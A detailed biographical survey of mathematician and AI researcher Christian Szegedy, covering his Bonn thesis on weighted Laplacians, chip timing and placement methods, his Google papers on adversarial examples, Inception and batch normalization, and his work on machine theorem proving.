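# Christian Szegedy: Career and Main Works, from Bonn Mathematics to Google, xAI and Formal Proof

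## Mathematics in Bonn and chip design, 1998 to 2010

Christian Szegedy is a mathematician and artificial intelligence researcher from Budapest. He earned his doctorate in mathematics at the University of Bonn in 2005 and worked on chip design until 2010. At Google he worked on image recognition and later on programs that prove theorems. He was one of the twelve founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and since leaving it he has worked on mathematics that a computer can check.

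| Years | Organisation | Post or field |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2005 | University of Bonn | Research assistant; doctorate in February 2005 |
| 2005–2010 | Cadence Design Systems | Research scientist, chip design software |
| 2010–2023 | Google | Image recognition, then theorem proving |
| 2023–February 2025 | xAI | Co-founder |
| 2025 | Morph Labs | Chief scientist (in post by September) |
| After xAI | Math Inc. | Machine-checked proof |

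The years 1998, 2005 and 2010 come from DeepAI's profile page *Christian Szegedy*. They are consistent with firmer documents: a Bonn technical report of 1999, the date on the doctoral thesis, and a Cadence patent application of August 2007. The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) gives 2023 as the year of xAI's founding, and Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) dates Szegedy's departure to February 2025. By 2 September 2025 he was chief scientist at Morph Labs, according to the TWIML AI podcast episode *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025). The date of his position at Math Inc. is less certain. His biography also appears on an undated Aletheai web page, beside that of the physicist Michael R. Douglas, which may indicate a newer position.

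### The thesis and its matching theorem

In his doctoral thesis, *Some Applications of the Weighted Combinatorial Laplacian*, Szegedy (2005) applied one kind of matrix to both matchings in graphs and the layout of computer chips. The doctorate is dated 22 February 2005. Bernhard Korte, who supervised the thesis, and Jens Vygen were the referees.

A graph consists of points (vertices) and edges that join pairs of them. If each edge has a numerical weight, the graph Laplacian L is a square matrix with one row and one column for each vertex. Its diagonal holds each vertex's total edge weight, and the negated edge weights appear elsewhere. It can be written as L = DWDᵀ, where D records which edges meet which vertices and W has the weights on its diagonal. If the vertices sit at positions x on a line, xᵀLx is the sum of w(x_u − x_v)² over all edges uv, which is the weighted sum of the squared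 edge lengths. Chip designers use the matrix for this reason, with wires as the edges.

The first half of the thesis concerns matchings. A perfect matching is a set of edges that touches every vertex exactly once. A graph is factor-critical if, whichever vertex is removed, the remaining graph has a perfect matching. An ear-decomposition builds a graph from a single vertex by adding paths, called ears, one at a time. Each ear begins and ends at vertices already present, possibly the same one, and all its inner vertices are new. An even ear has an even number of edges, and φ(G) is the smallest number of even ears in any ear-decomposition of the graph G. László Lovász proved in 1972 that a connected graph is factor-critical exactly when φ(G) = 0.

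The theorem links φ to the corank of a matrix, which is the number of its rows minus its rank. With positive real weights, the Laplacian of a connected graph always has corank 1, regardless of the graph's matchings. Szegedy therefore used fields of characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so nonzero weights can cancel at every vertex and make the whole diagonal zero. For a connected graph G, the smallest corank of a weighted Laplacian with zero diagonal over such fields is 1 + φ(G).

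A triangle illustrates the theorem. Two edges meet at each vertex, and their weights must add up to zero, so in characteristic 2 they must be equal. Setting all three weights to 1 gives a matrix with rows (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The first two rows add up to the third, so the rank is 2 and the corank is 1. The triangle is a single ear of three edges, so φ = 0. It is also factor-critical, because removing any vertex leaves one edge that covers the other two vertices.

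In a four-cycle the weights must again be equal. The rows are now (0, 1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0). Only two are distinct, so the rank is 2 and the corank is 2. The cycle is a single ear with four edges, so φ = 1. It is not factor-critical, because removing a vertex leaves three, which cannot have a perfect matching.

The field with elements 0 and 1 is enough for these two graphs but not for all graphs. The general proof uses unknowns as edge weights and requires only that they sum to zero at every vertex. Each row of the matrix therefore sums to zero, so deleting one vertex's row and column does not change the rank. If the corank is 1, the smaller matrix has a nonzero determinant. In characteristic 2, with a zero diagonal, the terms left after cancellation correspond to perfect matchings of the graph without the deleted vertex, so at least one such matching exists.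 For the converse, every factor-critical graph can be built from a single vertex by adding edges and replacing edges with paths of three edges. Szegedy checks that both operations preserve the corank.

This yields a short algorithm for φ, which substitutes random elements of a large finite field for the unknowns and computes the rank. The chance of a wrong answer shrinks as the field grows. For graphs the gain was modest, since András Frank had published a deterministic polynomial-time method in 1993. But the algebraic approach also worked on problems that had no known efficient method. For example, Szegedy's method decides in randomized polynomial time whether the edges of a graph can be directed so that there is no directed cycle and the vertices with an odd number of outgoing edges are exactly a prescribed set. He took this result as a strong sign that a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm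 exists, but did not find one.

The extension to matroids is joint work with Balázs Szegedy. A matroid is an abstract system of independent sets, such as sets of edges without cycles or sets of linearly independent vectors. In *Symplectic Spaces And Ear-Decomposition Of Matroids*, Szegedy and Szegedy (2006) studied matroids that can be represented by vectors over a field of characteristic 2. They proved that such a matroid has an ear-decomposition with only odd ears if and only if it can be represented by a space whose scalar product is a nondegenerate symplectic form. A form is symplectic if every vector has product zero with itself, and nondegenerate if only the zero vector has product zero with every vector. The zero diagonal in the graph theorem is the symplectic condition in matrix form.

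The approach also gave a new proof that the smallest edge sets whose contraction makes a graph factor-critical are the bases of a matroid. Contracting an edge shrinks it to a point. Frank had conjectured this result, and Zoltán Szigeti had proved it in 1996. The algebraic proof produces an explicit matrix for this matroid and also covers the wider class of matroids.

### Placing and sizing gates under time limits

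Bonn was a natural place for the second half of the thesis. *BonnTools*, by Korte, Rautenbach and Vygen, reports that Korte's institute had worked with IBM since 1987 and that engineers had used the institute's programs to design more than a thousand chips.

A chip consists of gates, which compute or store bits, and the wires between them. The designer chooses a position and size for each gate. Short wires save power and make the chip easier to wire. A larger gate drives its outputs faster, but it slows the gates that feed it and uses more power. Above all, every signal has to reach its storage element before that element stops accepting data. The number of signal paths grows exponentially with the size of the chip, so timing programs keep only the latest arrival time at each point. Each connection from u to v gives one constraint, a_u + d_uv ≤ a_v, where a is the arrival time and d is the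 delay.

Engineers had long handled timing by giving critical wires more weight in the quadratic placement, mostly by rules of thumb. Szegedy derived the weights from Lagrange multipliers, numbers that act as prices on violated constraints. Each round of the method has three steps:

1. With the prices fixed, find the placement or the gate sizes that minimise the cost plus the priced delays.
2. Move the prices in the direction of a subgradient, a substitute for the gradient at points where a function has kinks. Here this amounts to adding a multiple of each connection's delay to its price.
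3. Move the prices back into the set of permitted values.

The third step was the bottleneck. The prices must be nonnegative, and at every point with a free arrival time, the incoming prices must add up to the outgoing ones. Otherwise, shifting that arrival time without limit would push the priced cost to minus infinity. The permitted prices form nonnegative flows on the graph of timing constraints. Finding the nearest such flow exactly is a quadratic minimum-cost flow problem, and the running time of the known methods grew faster than the size of the chip. Chung-Ping Chen, Chris Chu and Martin Wong had observed that the total running time grew roughly as the number of vertices to the power 1.7. Szegedy judged that acceptable up to about 100,000 vertices, but chips at the time had timing graphs with millions of edges. Faster heuristics existed, but they had not been proven to converge.

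Szegedy and Dieter Rautenbach replaced the exact projection with a chain of easy ones. If C₁, …, C_m are convex sets and π_i moves a point to the nearest point of C_i, their update is

x_{k+1} = π₁ ∘ … ∘ π_m (x_k − ρ_k g_k / ‖g_k‖),

where g_k is a subgradient and ρ_k the step size. (For a maximum, as with the prices, the minus becomes a plus.) For the timing problem there are two sets. The first projection ignores signs and finds the nearest flow, which means solving a system of linear equations whose matrix is a graph Laplacian. The second sets all negative prices to zero. In practice well under 100 iterations of a standard equation solver gave a good approximation to the first, so the cost grew almost in proportion to the size of the graph.

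After one pass the prices may not form an exact flow, so the proof has to show that the error tends to zero. It does if the sets intersect "nicely", meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any point within δ of each set lies within ε of their intersection. The two sets used here meet this condition because they have flat faces, though some pairs of closed convex sets in three dimensions do not. Some subsequence of the points then converges to an optimum if the step sizes tend to zero, their sum diverges, and either the objective grows without bound or one of the sets is bounded.

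The guarantee applies only if gates are allowed to overlap and some solution meets every timing limit with room to spare. Szegedy concedes that the second condition typically fails early in a real design. The guarantee also covers placement and sizing only separately. Each problem is convex or can be made convex, but the combined problem is not convex, and he left open whether it could be solved efficiently.

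### The BonnTime test

Szegedy built the method into BonnTime, a timing program he developed mainly with Stephan Held, Jürgen Werber and Christoph Bartoschek as part of the cooperation with IBM. The published test covers gate sizing alone. Another Bonn program fixed the placement for each of eight chips. DelayOpt, the established optimisation suite, then set gate sizes and inserted repeaters, which refresh signals on long wires. The experimenters then reset all gates to their smallest size and used BonnTime to size them again, with the same settings for every chip and only seven iterations.

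| Chip | Gates | Power relative to DelayOpt | Change in worst slack | Run time (h:min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | 480,000 | 88% | +38 ps | 1:28 |
| Werner | 770,000 | 59% | +420 ps | 0:51 |
| Bernhard | 560,000 | 92% | +75 ps | 0:38 |
| Max | 440,000 | 71% | −12 ps | 0:24 |
| Ulrich | 2,070,000 | 76% | +250 ps | 3:12 |
| Hanno | 530,000 | 89% | −20 ps | 0:45 |
| Alex | 750,000 | 87% | +30 ps | 1:44 |
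| Walter | 120,000 | 108% | +90 ps | 0:33 |

Slack is the margin by which a signal meets its deadline, measured here in picoseconds (ps), so a positive change is an improvement. Power fell on every chip except Walter, the smallest of the eight and the one with the shortest clock cycle. The unweighted average over all eight is about 84% of DelayOpt's figure. Timing became slightly worse on two chips.

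Szegedy notes that the power figure counts only the input capacitance of the gates that the program could resize and leaves out wiring, clock trees and large blocks. BonnTime was at least ten times faster in every test, even when DelayOpt only sized gates, but he did not consider the run times fairly comparable because DelayOpt performs more complex operations. He adds that BonnTime could use only some of the logically equivalent gate types because it could not analyse the library of available gates.

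The figures are good evidence for BonnTime as a tool, but they do not isolate the effect of cyclic projections. The program also used heuristics without convergence proofs and a last step that worked directly on the most critical gates. This step alone could improve the worst slack by some hundred picoseconds. A purer version sometimes used much less power but needed more than 50 iterations to reach acceptable timing. Isolating the effect of cyclic projections would require a comparison with the same program using exact projection.

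### Cadence and placement stability

Szegedy continued to work on placement when he moved to Cadence, a maker of chip design software in California. He had already remarked in his thesis that a small change in the list of gates and connections should have only a limited effect on the layout. With Philip Chong, he made this the main goal of a new method, grid morphing. Chong and Szegedy (2007) argued in *A morphing approach to address placement stability* that designers increasingly correct errors step by step, and that developers of placement programs had neglected this way of working.

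Stability here means that small differences between two starting designs lead to only small differences between the finished designs. If an engineer replaces a few gates to fix a late signal, an unstable program may rearrange distant parts of the chip that already met their limits, and the engineer then has to check and repair those too.

The trouble tends to arise when a program spreads out gates that overlap. The patent by Chong and Szegedy (2010), *Methods, systems, and computer program products for grid-morphing techniques*, describes a way to do this while largely keeping the gates' relative positions. The program lays a regular grid over the chip and gives each cell a target area. It then moves the corners of the cells to reach those areas, keeping changes in the distances between neighbouring corners as small as it can. The gates move with their cells. In one version, each cell has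 a "pressure" that depends on its target and actual areas, and the program shifts the border between two neighbours until their pressures balance. The program repeats the process until the gates are spread out enough, and it can alternate this with local improvements to the layout.

Chong and Szegedy compare this approach with three others. Recursive partitioning splits the chip and its gates into ever smaller regions, and a small change in the input can send gates to different regions. Force-directed methods push overlapping gates apart, but it is hard to determine how strongly to push them. Grid warping, which Zhong Xiu and colleagues published in 2004, also deforms a grid, but it minimises wire length and takes more computation.

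Their claim that no existing approach had emphasised stability is too strong, at least for Szegedy's former group. Korte and colleagues name stability as one reason for using quadratic placement, whose solution hardly changes when the list of connections changes slightly. Their partitioning step also minimises the total movement of gates. Grid morphing differs in making small movement the explicit objective of the spreading step. The patent was granted on 15 June 2010, the year Szegedy joined Google as a software engineer.

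## Image recognition at Google and the disputes over why it worked

Szegedy's best-known papers from Google concern convolutional networks, which slide small grids of learned weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs, and later layers combine the responses into larger patterns. The main public test was the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled images. The organisers ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the program's five best guesses.

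Between 2013 and 2015 Szegedy co-wrote three papers that shaped this field. Their results have lasted better than the explanations that came with them.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and five colleagues showed that a barely visible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. Szegedy was the first author. The introduction to *Christian Szegedy Interview (by Alex at scale.ai)*, from after he had moved to formal reasoning, credits him alone with discovering adversarial examples. That is too generous, since later papers also cite separate 2013 work by Battista Biggio and colleagues.

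The method looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. For an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a wrong label l, the task is to find the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

It is hard to compute exactly the smallest change r that makes a network give an image x the wrong label l. Szegedy and his co-authors instead minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l), where c sets the penalty on large changes and the loss is small when the network favours l. They searched over values of c and found a small change that still produced the wrong label.

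By changing pixels slightly, Szegedy and his colleagues made every network they tested misclassify every image they tried. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, labeled randomly chosen photographs as ostriches after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. Random noise did far less damage. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, deliberate changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but accuracy was 51%.

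The changes also transferred between networks, though the smallest ones transferred only weakly to a network trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits in half and trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one on the second. Changes designed for one of the first two networks caused errors on 26.2% of test digits in the other and on 5.9% in the network trained on the second half. Random noise of similar size caused errors on 2.6% and 2.4%. Enlarging the changes to 0.1 raised the error rates to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused errors on less than 3%.

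Szegedy and his co-authors suggested, only as a possibility, that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" in the space of images. The pockets would be so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered, like the rational numbers, that one lies near almost every image. One of their results counts against any explanation that depends on deep networks. A linear classifier with no hidden layers failed completely at an average distortion of 0.062, about the same as the 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers.

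A year later, Szegedy co-wrote a paper that gave a different explanation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier computes a score w·x, the sum of its inputs multiplied by their weights. If every one of n inputs moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by εmn, where m is now the average size of a weight. Each input changes by only ε, but the rise in the score grows with n.

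Suppose an image has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 inputs, and every weight has size 0.01. Changing each input by 0.007, in the direction set by the sign of its weight, shifts the score by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel and the typical shift is only about 0.03. This also explains why noise has little effect.

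For a network, the same idea gives a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ).

Here J is the training loss and η is the change to the image. A step of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness difference in an 8-bit image, changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the attack raised a strong network's error rate to 89.4%. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked digits cut this to 17.9%, though the network still assigned high confidence to its remaining mistakes. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate between 86% and 90%.

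The success of a one-step attack is good evidence that networks are close to linear around ordinary images, but it does not explain why they give weight to patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answered that these patterns help to predict the label. With labels y = ±1, they call a feature f useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, which means that it tends to agree with the label. A feature is robustly useful if this average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each image. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

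Their main experiment used images that seemed to have the wrong labels. They might take a photograph of a dog, change it slightly so that an existing network classified it as a cat, and label it "cat". They altered and relabeled a whole training set this way, then trained a new network on it. The new network classified unaltered test images with good accuracy, so the small changes must have contained patterns that real cats also have. If adversarial examples were only meaningless pockets, the new network should have learned nothing useful about cats.

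In a second experiment, Ilyas and his co-authors rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by a network already trained to resist attacks. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way also showed considerable resistance. When they used a normal network to rebuild the images instead, the new network showed almost none.

This explanation also accounts for transfer between networks, because different networks are likely to learn the same fragile features. It is compatible with the linear account, which describes how weak signals add up but not what they contain. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that these features are the only cause, and they cite adversarial examples constructed by Preetum Nakkiran that do not use them.

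In 2025, researchers were still studying what causes adversarial examples and how to defend against them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the weakness to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) aims to detect altered inputs, a more limited goal than building a classifier that resists every attack.

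### Inception

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced Inception, a network design that runs filters of several sizes side by side. GoogLeNet was the version entered in the 2014 ImageNet contest. Szegedy was the first of nine authors, and the design began as his case study.

Szegedy started from a theorem by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues. It shows how, under strong conditions, to build the best sparse network, one with few connections, layer by layer, by grouping units whose outputs are correlated. Computers handle irregular sparse networks badly because finding the scattered numbers in memory takes longer than the arithmetic. Szegedy therefore tried to guess what this method would produce for images and approximate it with ordinary dense filters. He expected most correlated units to lie at the same place in the image, where 1×1 filters could cover them,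 and fewer to be spread over larger areas, requiring 3×3 or 5×5 filters.

An Inception block sends its input through these three kinds of filter and a pooling path, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. It then joins the four outputs. The difficulty is the cost of the large filters. In GoogLeNet's first block, the input is a 28×28 grid with 192 numbers, or channels, at each position. Applying 32 filters of size 5×5 directly would take

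28 × 28 × 25 × 192 × 32 ≈ 120.4 million multiplications.

GoogLeNet first uses 16 filters of size 1×1 to reduce the 192 channels to 16. This takes 2.4 million multiplications, and the 5×5 filters then need only 10.0 million. The same calculation for the whole block, in millions of multiplications, gives:

| Path | Output channels | Without reduction | With reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 64 | 10 | 10 |
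| 3×3 | 128 | 173 | 101 |
| 5×5 | 32 | 120 | 12 |
| Pooling, then 1×1 | 32 | 5 | 5 |
| Whole block | 256 | 308 | 128 |

The reduction saves about 58% of the computation in this block. The 1×1 filters after pooling, which appear in both columns, also limit the number of channels. Without them, the pooling path would pass on all 192 channels and the output would grow from block to block.

GoogLeNet had 22 layers with learned weights and one twelfth as many parameters as the 2012 winner. It took first place in the 2014 classification contest with a top-5 error of 6.67%, ahead of VGG with 7.32% and MSRA with 7.35%. But the winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image, which required 1,008 evaluations per image. A single network with one crop had an error of 10.07%.

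The team also won the contest for locating objects, with a mean average precision of 43.9% against 40.7% for the runner-up. Combining several networks mattered there too, since the best single network in that comparison, from the team Deep Insight, scored 40.2% against GoogLeNet's 38.0%.

Szegedy and his colleagues wrote that it was "still questionable" whether the quality of their network came from the principles behind it. They thought a convincing test would be an automated system that used the same principles to find good networks in other fields, even if those networks looked very different. The contest could not settle the question, and VGG came close with a plainer stack of small filters and no parallel paths. Inception's results support it as an efficient design but are weak evidence for the theory of sparse networks that inspired it.

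*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) used a later version of the Inception network that replaced each 5×5 layer with two successive 3×3 layers. The series continued with *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, which TWIML AI lists among Szegedy's works.

### Batch normalization

Szegedy was the second of two authors on the batch normalization paper, after his Google colleague Sergey Ioffe. Networks usually train on small groups of examples, called mini-batches. Batch normalization takes the values x₁, …, x_m that one unit produces for a mini-batch, computes their mean μ and variance σ², and replaces each value with

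x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε), yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β.

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β along with its other weights.

The four values 3, 9, 11 and 17 have a mean of 10, and their differences from it are −7, −1, 1 and 7. The variance is (49 + 1 + 1 + 49) / 4 = 25, so the standard deviation is 5. Ignoring ε, the normalized values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. With γ = 2 and β = 1, they become −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8. With γ = 5 and β = 10, the original values return, so the network can undo the normalization if that works best.

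The result for one example depends on the others in its batch. If 37 replaces 17, the mean rises to 15 and the first input, 3, becomes about −0.92 instead of −1.4. Ioffe and Szegedy found that this variation helped prevent overfitting. After training, the network uses fixed estimates of the mean and variance, so its answer for an image no longer depends on other images.

Training has to take the normalization into account. Suppose a unit adds a learned constant b and then subtracts the mean, but the training step ignores the effect of b on that mean. The step may increase b to reduce the error, but the subtraction cancels the increase and the error stays the same. The next step increases b again, so b can grow without limit. Ioffe and Szegedy avoided this by computing gradients through the mean and variance as well.

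They tested the method on their Inception variant. The table gives the number of training steps needed to reach 72.2% accuracy with a single guess per image, which was the original network's best result.

| Network | Steps to 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With other changes, learning rate ×5 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
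| With other changes, learning rate ×30 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 14 times fewer training steps comes from the third row. Batch normalization alone made training about 2.3 times faster. The other changes included removing dropout (a technique that randomly switches off units) and shuffling the examples more thoroughly. But the larger gain also depended on batch normalization, because at five times the learning rate the original Inception's weights grew beyond what the computer could represent. According to kyscg (2025), in *BatchNorm ten years on*, Ioffe later said that training took thirty days at first, fifteen with batch normalization and three with higher learning rates.

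Six such networks combined reached a top-5 error of 4.82% on the ImageNet test set, down from the previous best of 4.94%. Ioffe and Szegedy noted that this also beat the estimated accuracy of human raters.

### The dispute over internal covariate shift

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the gain to reducing what they called internal covariate shift. Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, so when the earlier weights change, the distribution of those outputs changes and the later layer has to adapt again. The problem is worse with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is almost flat for large positive and negative inputs. If a shift pushes values into the flat parts, gradients nearly vanish and learning slows.

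Ioffe and Szegedy's direct evidence came from a small network trained on MNIST. They plotted the inputs to one typical unit and found that their distribution moved much less with batch normalization. The network also learned faster, but the experiment did not show that the steadier inputs were the cause.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues separated the two effects by adding random noise after the batch normalization layers, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. The distributions became less stable than in a network without batch normalization, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization and much better than one without it. The same amount of noise prevented the unnormalized network from training at all.

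Because the mean and variance may be the wrong measure of the shift, Santurkar and her co-authors also measured the difference between a layer's gradient before and after the earlier layers update their weights. Batch normalization often increased this difference. The effect was strongest in 25-layer linear networks, which had almost no shift without batch normalization, while with it the two gradients were nearly uncorrelated.

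Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, meaning that the loss and its gradient change less abruptly as the weights move. The current gradient then stays accurate over a longer distance, so training can take larger steps. In their tests, batch normalization made gradients nearly 100 times more predictable, especially early in training. Other forms of normalization gave similar gains even though they made the distributions shift more than in an unnormalized network.

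The evidence against covariate shift is stronger than the evidence that smoothness is the whole explanation. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) proves the smoothing effect, but the benefit holds only "in certain situations", such as when the learned scale γ is smaller than the standard deviation of the batch.

Part of the original paper's argument also still holds. Ioffe and Szegedy pointed out that multiplying all of a layer's weights by a positive number a leaves its normalized output unchanged but divides the gradient for those weights by a. Larger weights therefore receive smaller updates, which helps explain why high learning rates are safe. Santurkar and her co-authors regarded such properties as simple consequences of the formula and looked for a deeper cause.

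Despite the dispute, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave Ioffe and Szegedy its Test of Time Award for the paper on 16 July 2025. Ioffe gave the award talk. Its subtitle in ICML's listing, *Batch Normalization* (2025), is "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected". An automated review on Conference Intel's *Batch Normalization* page describes him as honest about the error in the covariate shift account, while kyscg records only that he discussed later research for and against that account.

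Szegedy no longer accepts the original explanation of why batch normalization works, according to the hosts' summary of *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math*, an episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck released on 4 May 2026. The summary does not include the explanation he now prefers. The conversation also covered whether networks need normalization at all. Zhuang Liu, a guest on another episode, *What Actually Matters in AI?* (2026), had worked on transformers that replace their usual normalization layers with a simple function called dynamic tanh. Batch normalization is still standard in convolutional networks, according to IEEE's *Batch normalization*.

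In the same May 2026 episode, Szegedy predicted that transformers would not be the dominant architecture in five years. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, let each part of an input draw directly on the other parts. Liu's earlier work on ConvNeXt gives the forecast some indirect support, because it showed that carefully designed convolutional networks can match transformers in image recognition. But displacing transformers across AI would be a much larger step.

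## Teaching machines to prove theorems, 2016 to 2023

By 2016 Szegedy was applying the convolutional networks from his image work to mathematical proofs. Because a computer can check a formal proof, a network can learn from proofs without the human labeling that photographs require.

### What a proof assistant checks

Formalization means writing a statement or proof in a language that a computer can check, and a proof assistant is the program that checks it. Mizar, HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq and Lean are examples. Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*, illustrate the process with a very short statement:

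∀x ∈ ℕ: x + 0 = x.

In English, this reads "for every natural number x, x plus zero equals x". In HOL Light, the user enters the statement as a goal and then applies tactics, which are small proof procedures. A tactic can fail, prove the goal or replace it with subgoals. One tactic uses the induction theorem to replace this goal with two subgoals: that 0 + 0 = 0, and that if x + 0 = x, then (x + 1) + 0 = x + 1. An arithmetic tactic proves both. Earlier theorems that a tactic uses, such as the induction theorem, are called premises.

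Bansal, Loos and colleagues (2019) explain in *HOList* that only a core of about 400 lines of HOL Light's code can create a theorem, and it does so from a few basic rules. Tactics can be complicated and may contain mistakes, but they cannot produce a false theorem unless the core itself has an error. A learning system can therefore guess freely, since a bad guess only wastes time. Each proof it finds is a correct training example that no person has to check.

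Failures are less informative because the statement may be false or the search too weak. The core also checks only the statement as written, so it cannot detect when that differs from what the user meant.

### DeepMath and the choice of premises

Automatic provers search for proofs without human help, but the number of possible steps becomes enormous when they start from thousands of known facts. Premise selection means choosing the few facts likely to help. *DeepMath* (Alemi, Chollet and colleagues, 2016) was the first work to apply deep learning to theorem proving on a large scale. Szegedy was one of its six authors, who listed themselves alphabetically and declared equal contributions.

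Their data came from the Mizar library of 57,917 theorems. Earlier automatic methods had proved 32,524 of them, and the group trained on those proofs but held back about a tenth of the theorems for tests. One network turned the conjecture into a list of numbers, a second did the same for a possible premise, and a third estimated whether the premise would help. About 60% of the words in the library occurred fewer than ten times, too rarely for a network to learn them well. The best single model therefore represented each defined symbol by the numbers that an earlier network had computed from its definition.

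An automatic prover called E tried the 16 highest-ranked premises, then 32, and so on up to 1,024. The baseline used hand-designed features and looked for similar theorems that already had proofs.

| Method | Proved with at most 16 premises | Proved with at most 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.6% | 65.1% |
| Network reading single characters | 25.1% | 64.3% |
| Network using definitions | 26.8% | 66.4% |
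| Average of both networks | 30.5% | 67.9% |

The networks also proved different theorems from the baseline. Together, the definition network and the baseline proved 74.25% of the test set. These percentages all refer to theorems that automatic provers had already proved. Of the roughly 25,400 theorems that those provers had not proved, two of the new models proved 823, or about 3%.

### Guiding the search in E

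DeepMath chose the premises before the search began. In *Deep Network Guided Proof Search*, Loos, Irving and colleagues (2017) used a network during the search. E breaks the premises and the negated conjecture into simple "or" statements, called clauses, and looks for a contradiction. At each step it picks one clause and derives its consequences. The network estimated how likely each clause was to appear in a finished proof.

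In the time the network took to evaluate one clause, E could take hundreds or thousands of ordinary steps. With selected premises, alternating between the network's guidance and E's own rules proved only 383 hard theorems, while the rules alone proved 458. Loos and colleagues therefore used this mixture for 20 minutes and then let E's fast rules finish the search in another 10.

They tested this on 25,361 Mizar theorems that earlier automatic methods had failed to prove. With two sets of selected premises, a simple convolutional network proved 1,101 of them, compared with 674 for E's own rules. That is a gain of 63%, although the paper's text gives 86%. A larger network predicted useful clauses more accurately but was slower, and it proved only 997. All the methods together proved 1,866 theorems, or 7.36%, which raised the share of the library with an automatic proof from 56% to 59%.

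### HOList and learning without human proofs

E works in first-order logic, where "for all" can range over objects such as numbers but not directly over functions or properties. HOL Light uses higher-order logic, where it can range over all of these. HOList turned HOL Light into a training environment and benchmark with 29,462 theorems and lemmas. Many came from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of equal spheres, a proof that took more than 20 person-years.

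The accompanying prover, DeepHOL, chose among 41 tactics and ranked the possible premises. After training only on human proofs, it proved 32.65% of 3,225 held-out theorems. Bansal and colleagues then added a loop in which the prover attempted 2,000 randomly chosen training theorems each round and the network learned from the proofs it found. The best version proved 38.9%. HOL Light's built-in first-order prover, given no premises, proved 6.1%.

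In the follow-up, Bansal and colleagues removed the human proofs. The old loop stalled at 7.0% because a prover that finds no new proofs has nothing new to learn from. They solved this by adding premises that shared symbols with the goal, giving more weight to rare symbols. A symbol that occurs in n of N theorems has weight log(N/n).

Most of these extra premises were irrelevant, but adding a few did little harm. HOL Light's first-order tactic still succeeded in 87% of trials with eight random premises added, though in only 6% with 32. After each successful proof, the system removed the premises it had not needed and learned to rank them lower.

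| Training material | Held-out theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Human proofs only | 49.95% |
| Own proofs, without added premises | 7.0% |
| Own proofs, with added premises | 56.3% |
| Human and own proofs, with added premises | 59.9% |

The results in all four rows come from a newer network that processes formulas as graphs, so the added premises alone do not explain the improvement over DeepHOL's 38.9%. One training run used more than 25 years of processor time over five days. The system no longer needed human proofs, but people had written all 10,214 theorems it trained on.

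### The argument of 2020

Autoformalization is the use of AI to formalize ordinary mathematical text. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Szegedy (2020) argued that autoformalization could lead to general reasoning in mathematics and computer science. He had worked out the steps in a July 2019 draft with the same title.

The argument starts from the premise that anything people can specify precisely, including a computer program or a physical model, is open to mathematical reasoning. A system that could learn any area of mathematics should therefore be able to learn other sciences once someone has formalized them.

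Such a system needs a very wide range of statements for training and testing. The largest hand-made libraries held tens of thousands of theorems, a tiny part of known mathematics. Formalization was slow and required programming skills that few mathematicians wanted to learn, so Szegedy thought it highly unlikely that people would formalize the rest in the coming decades without automation.

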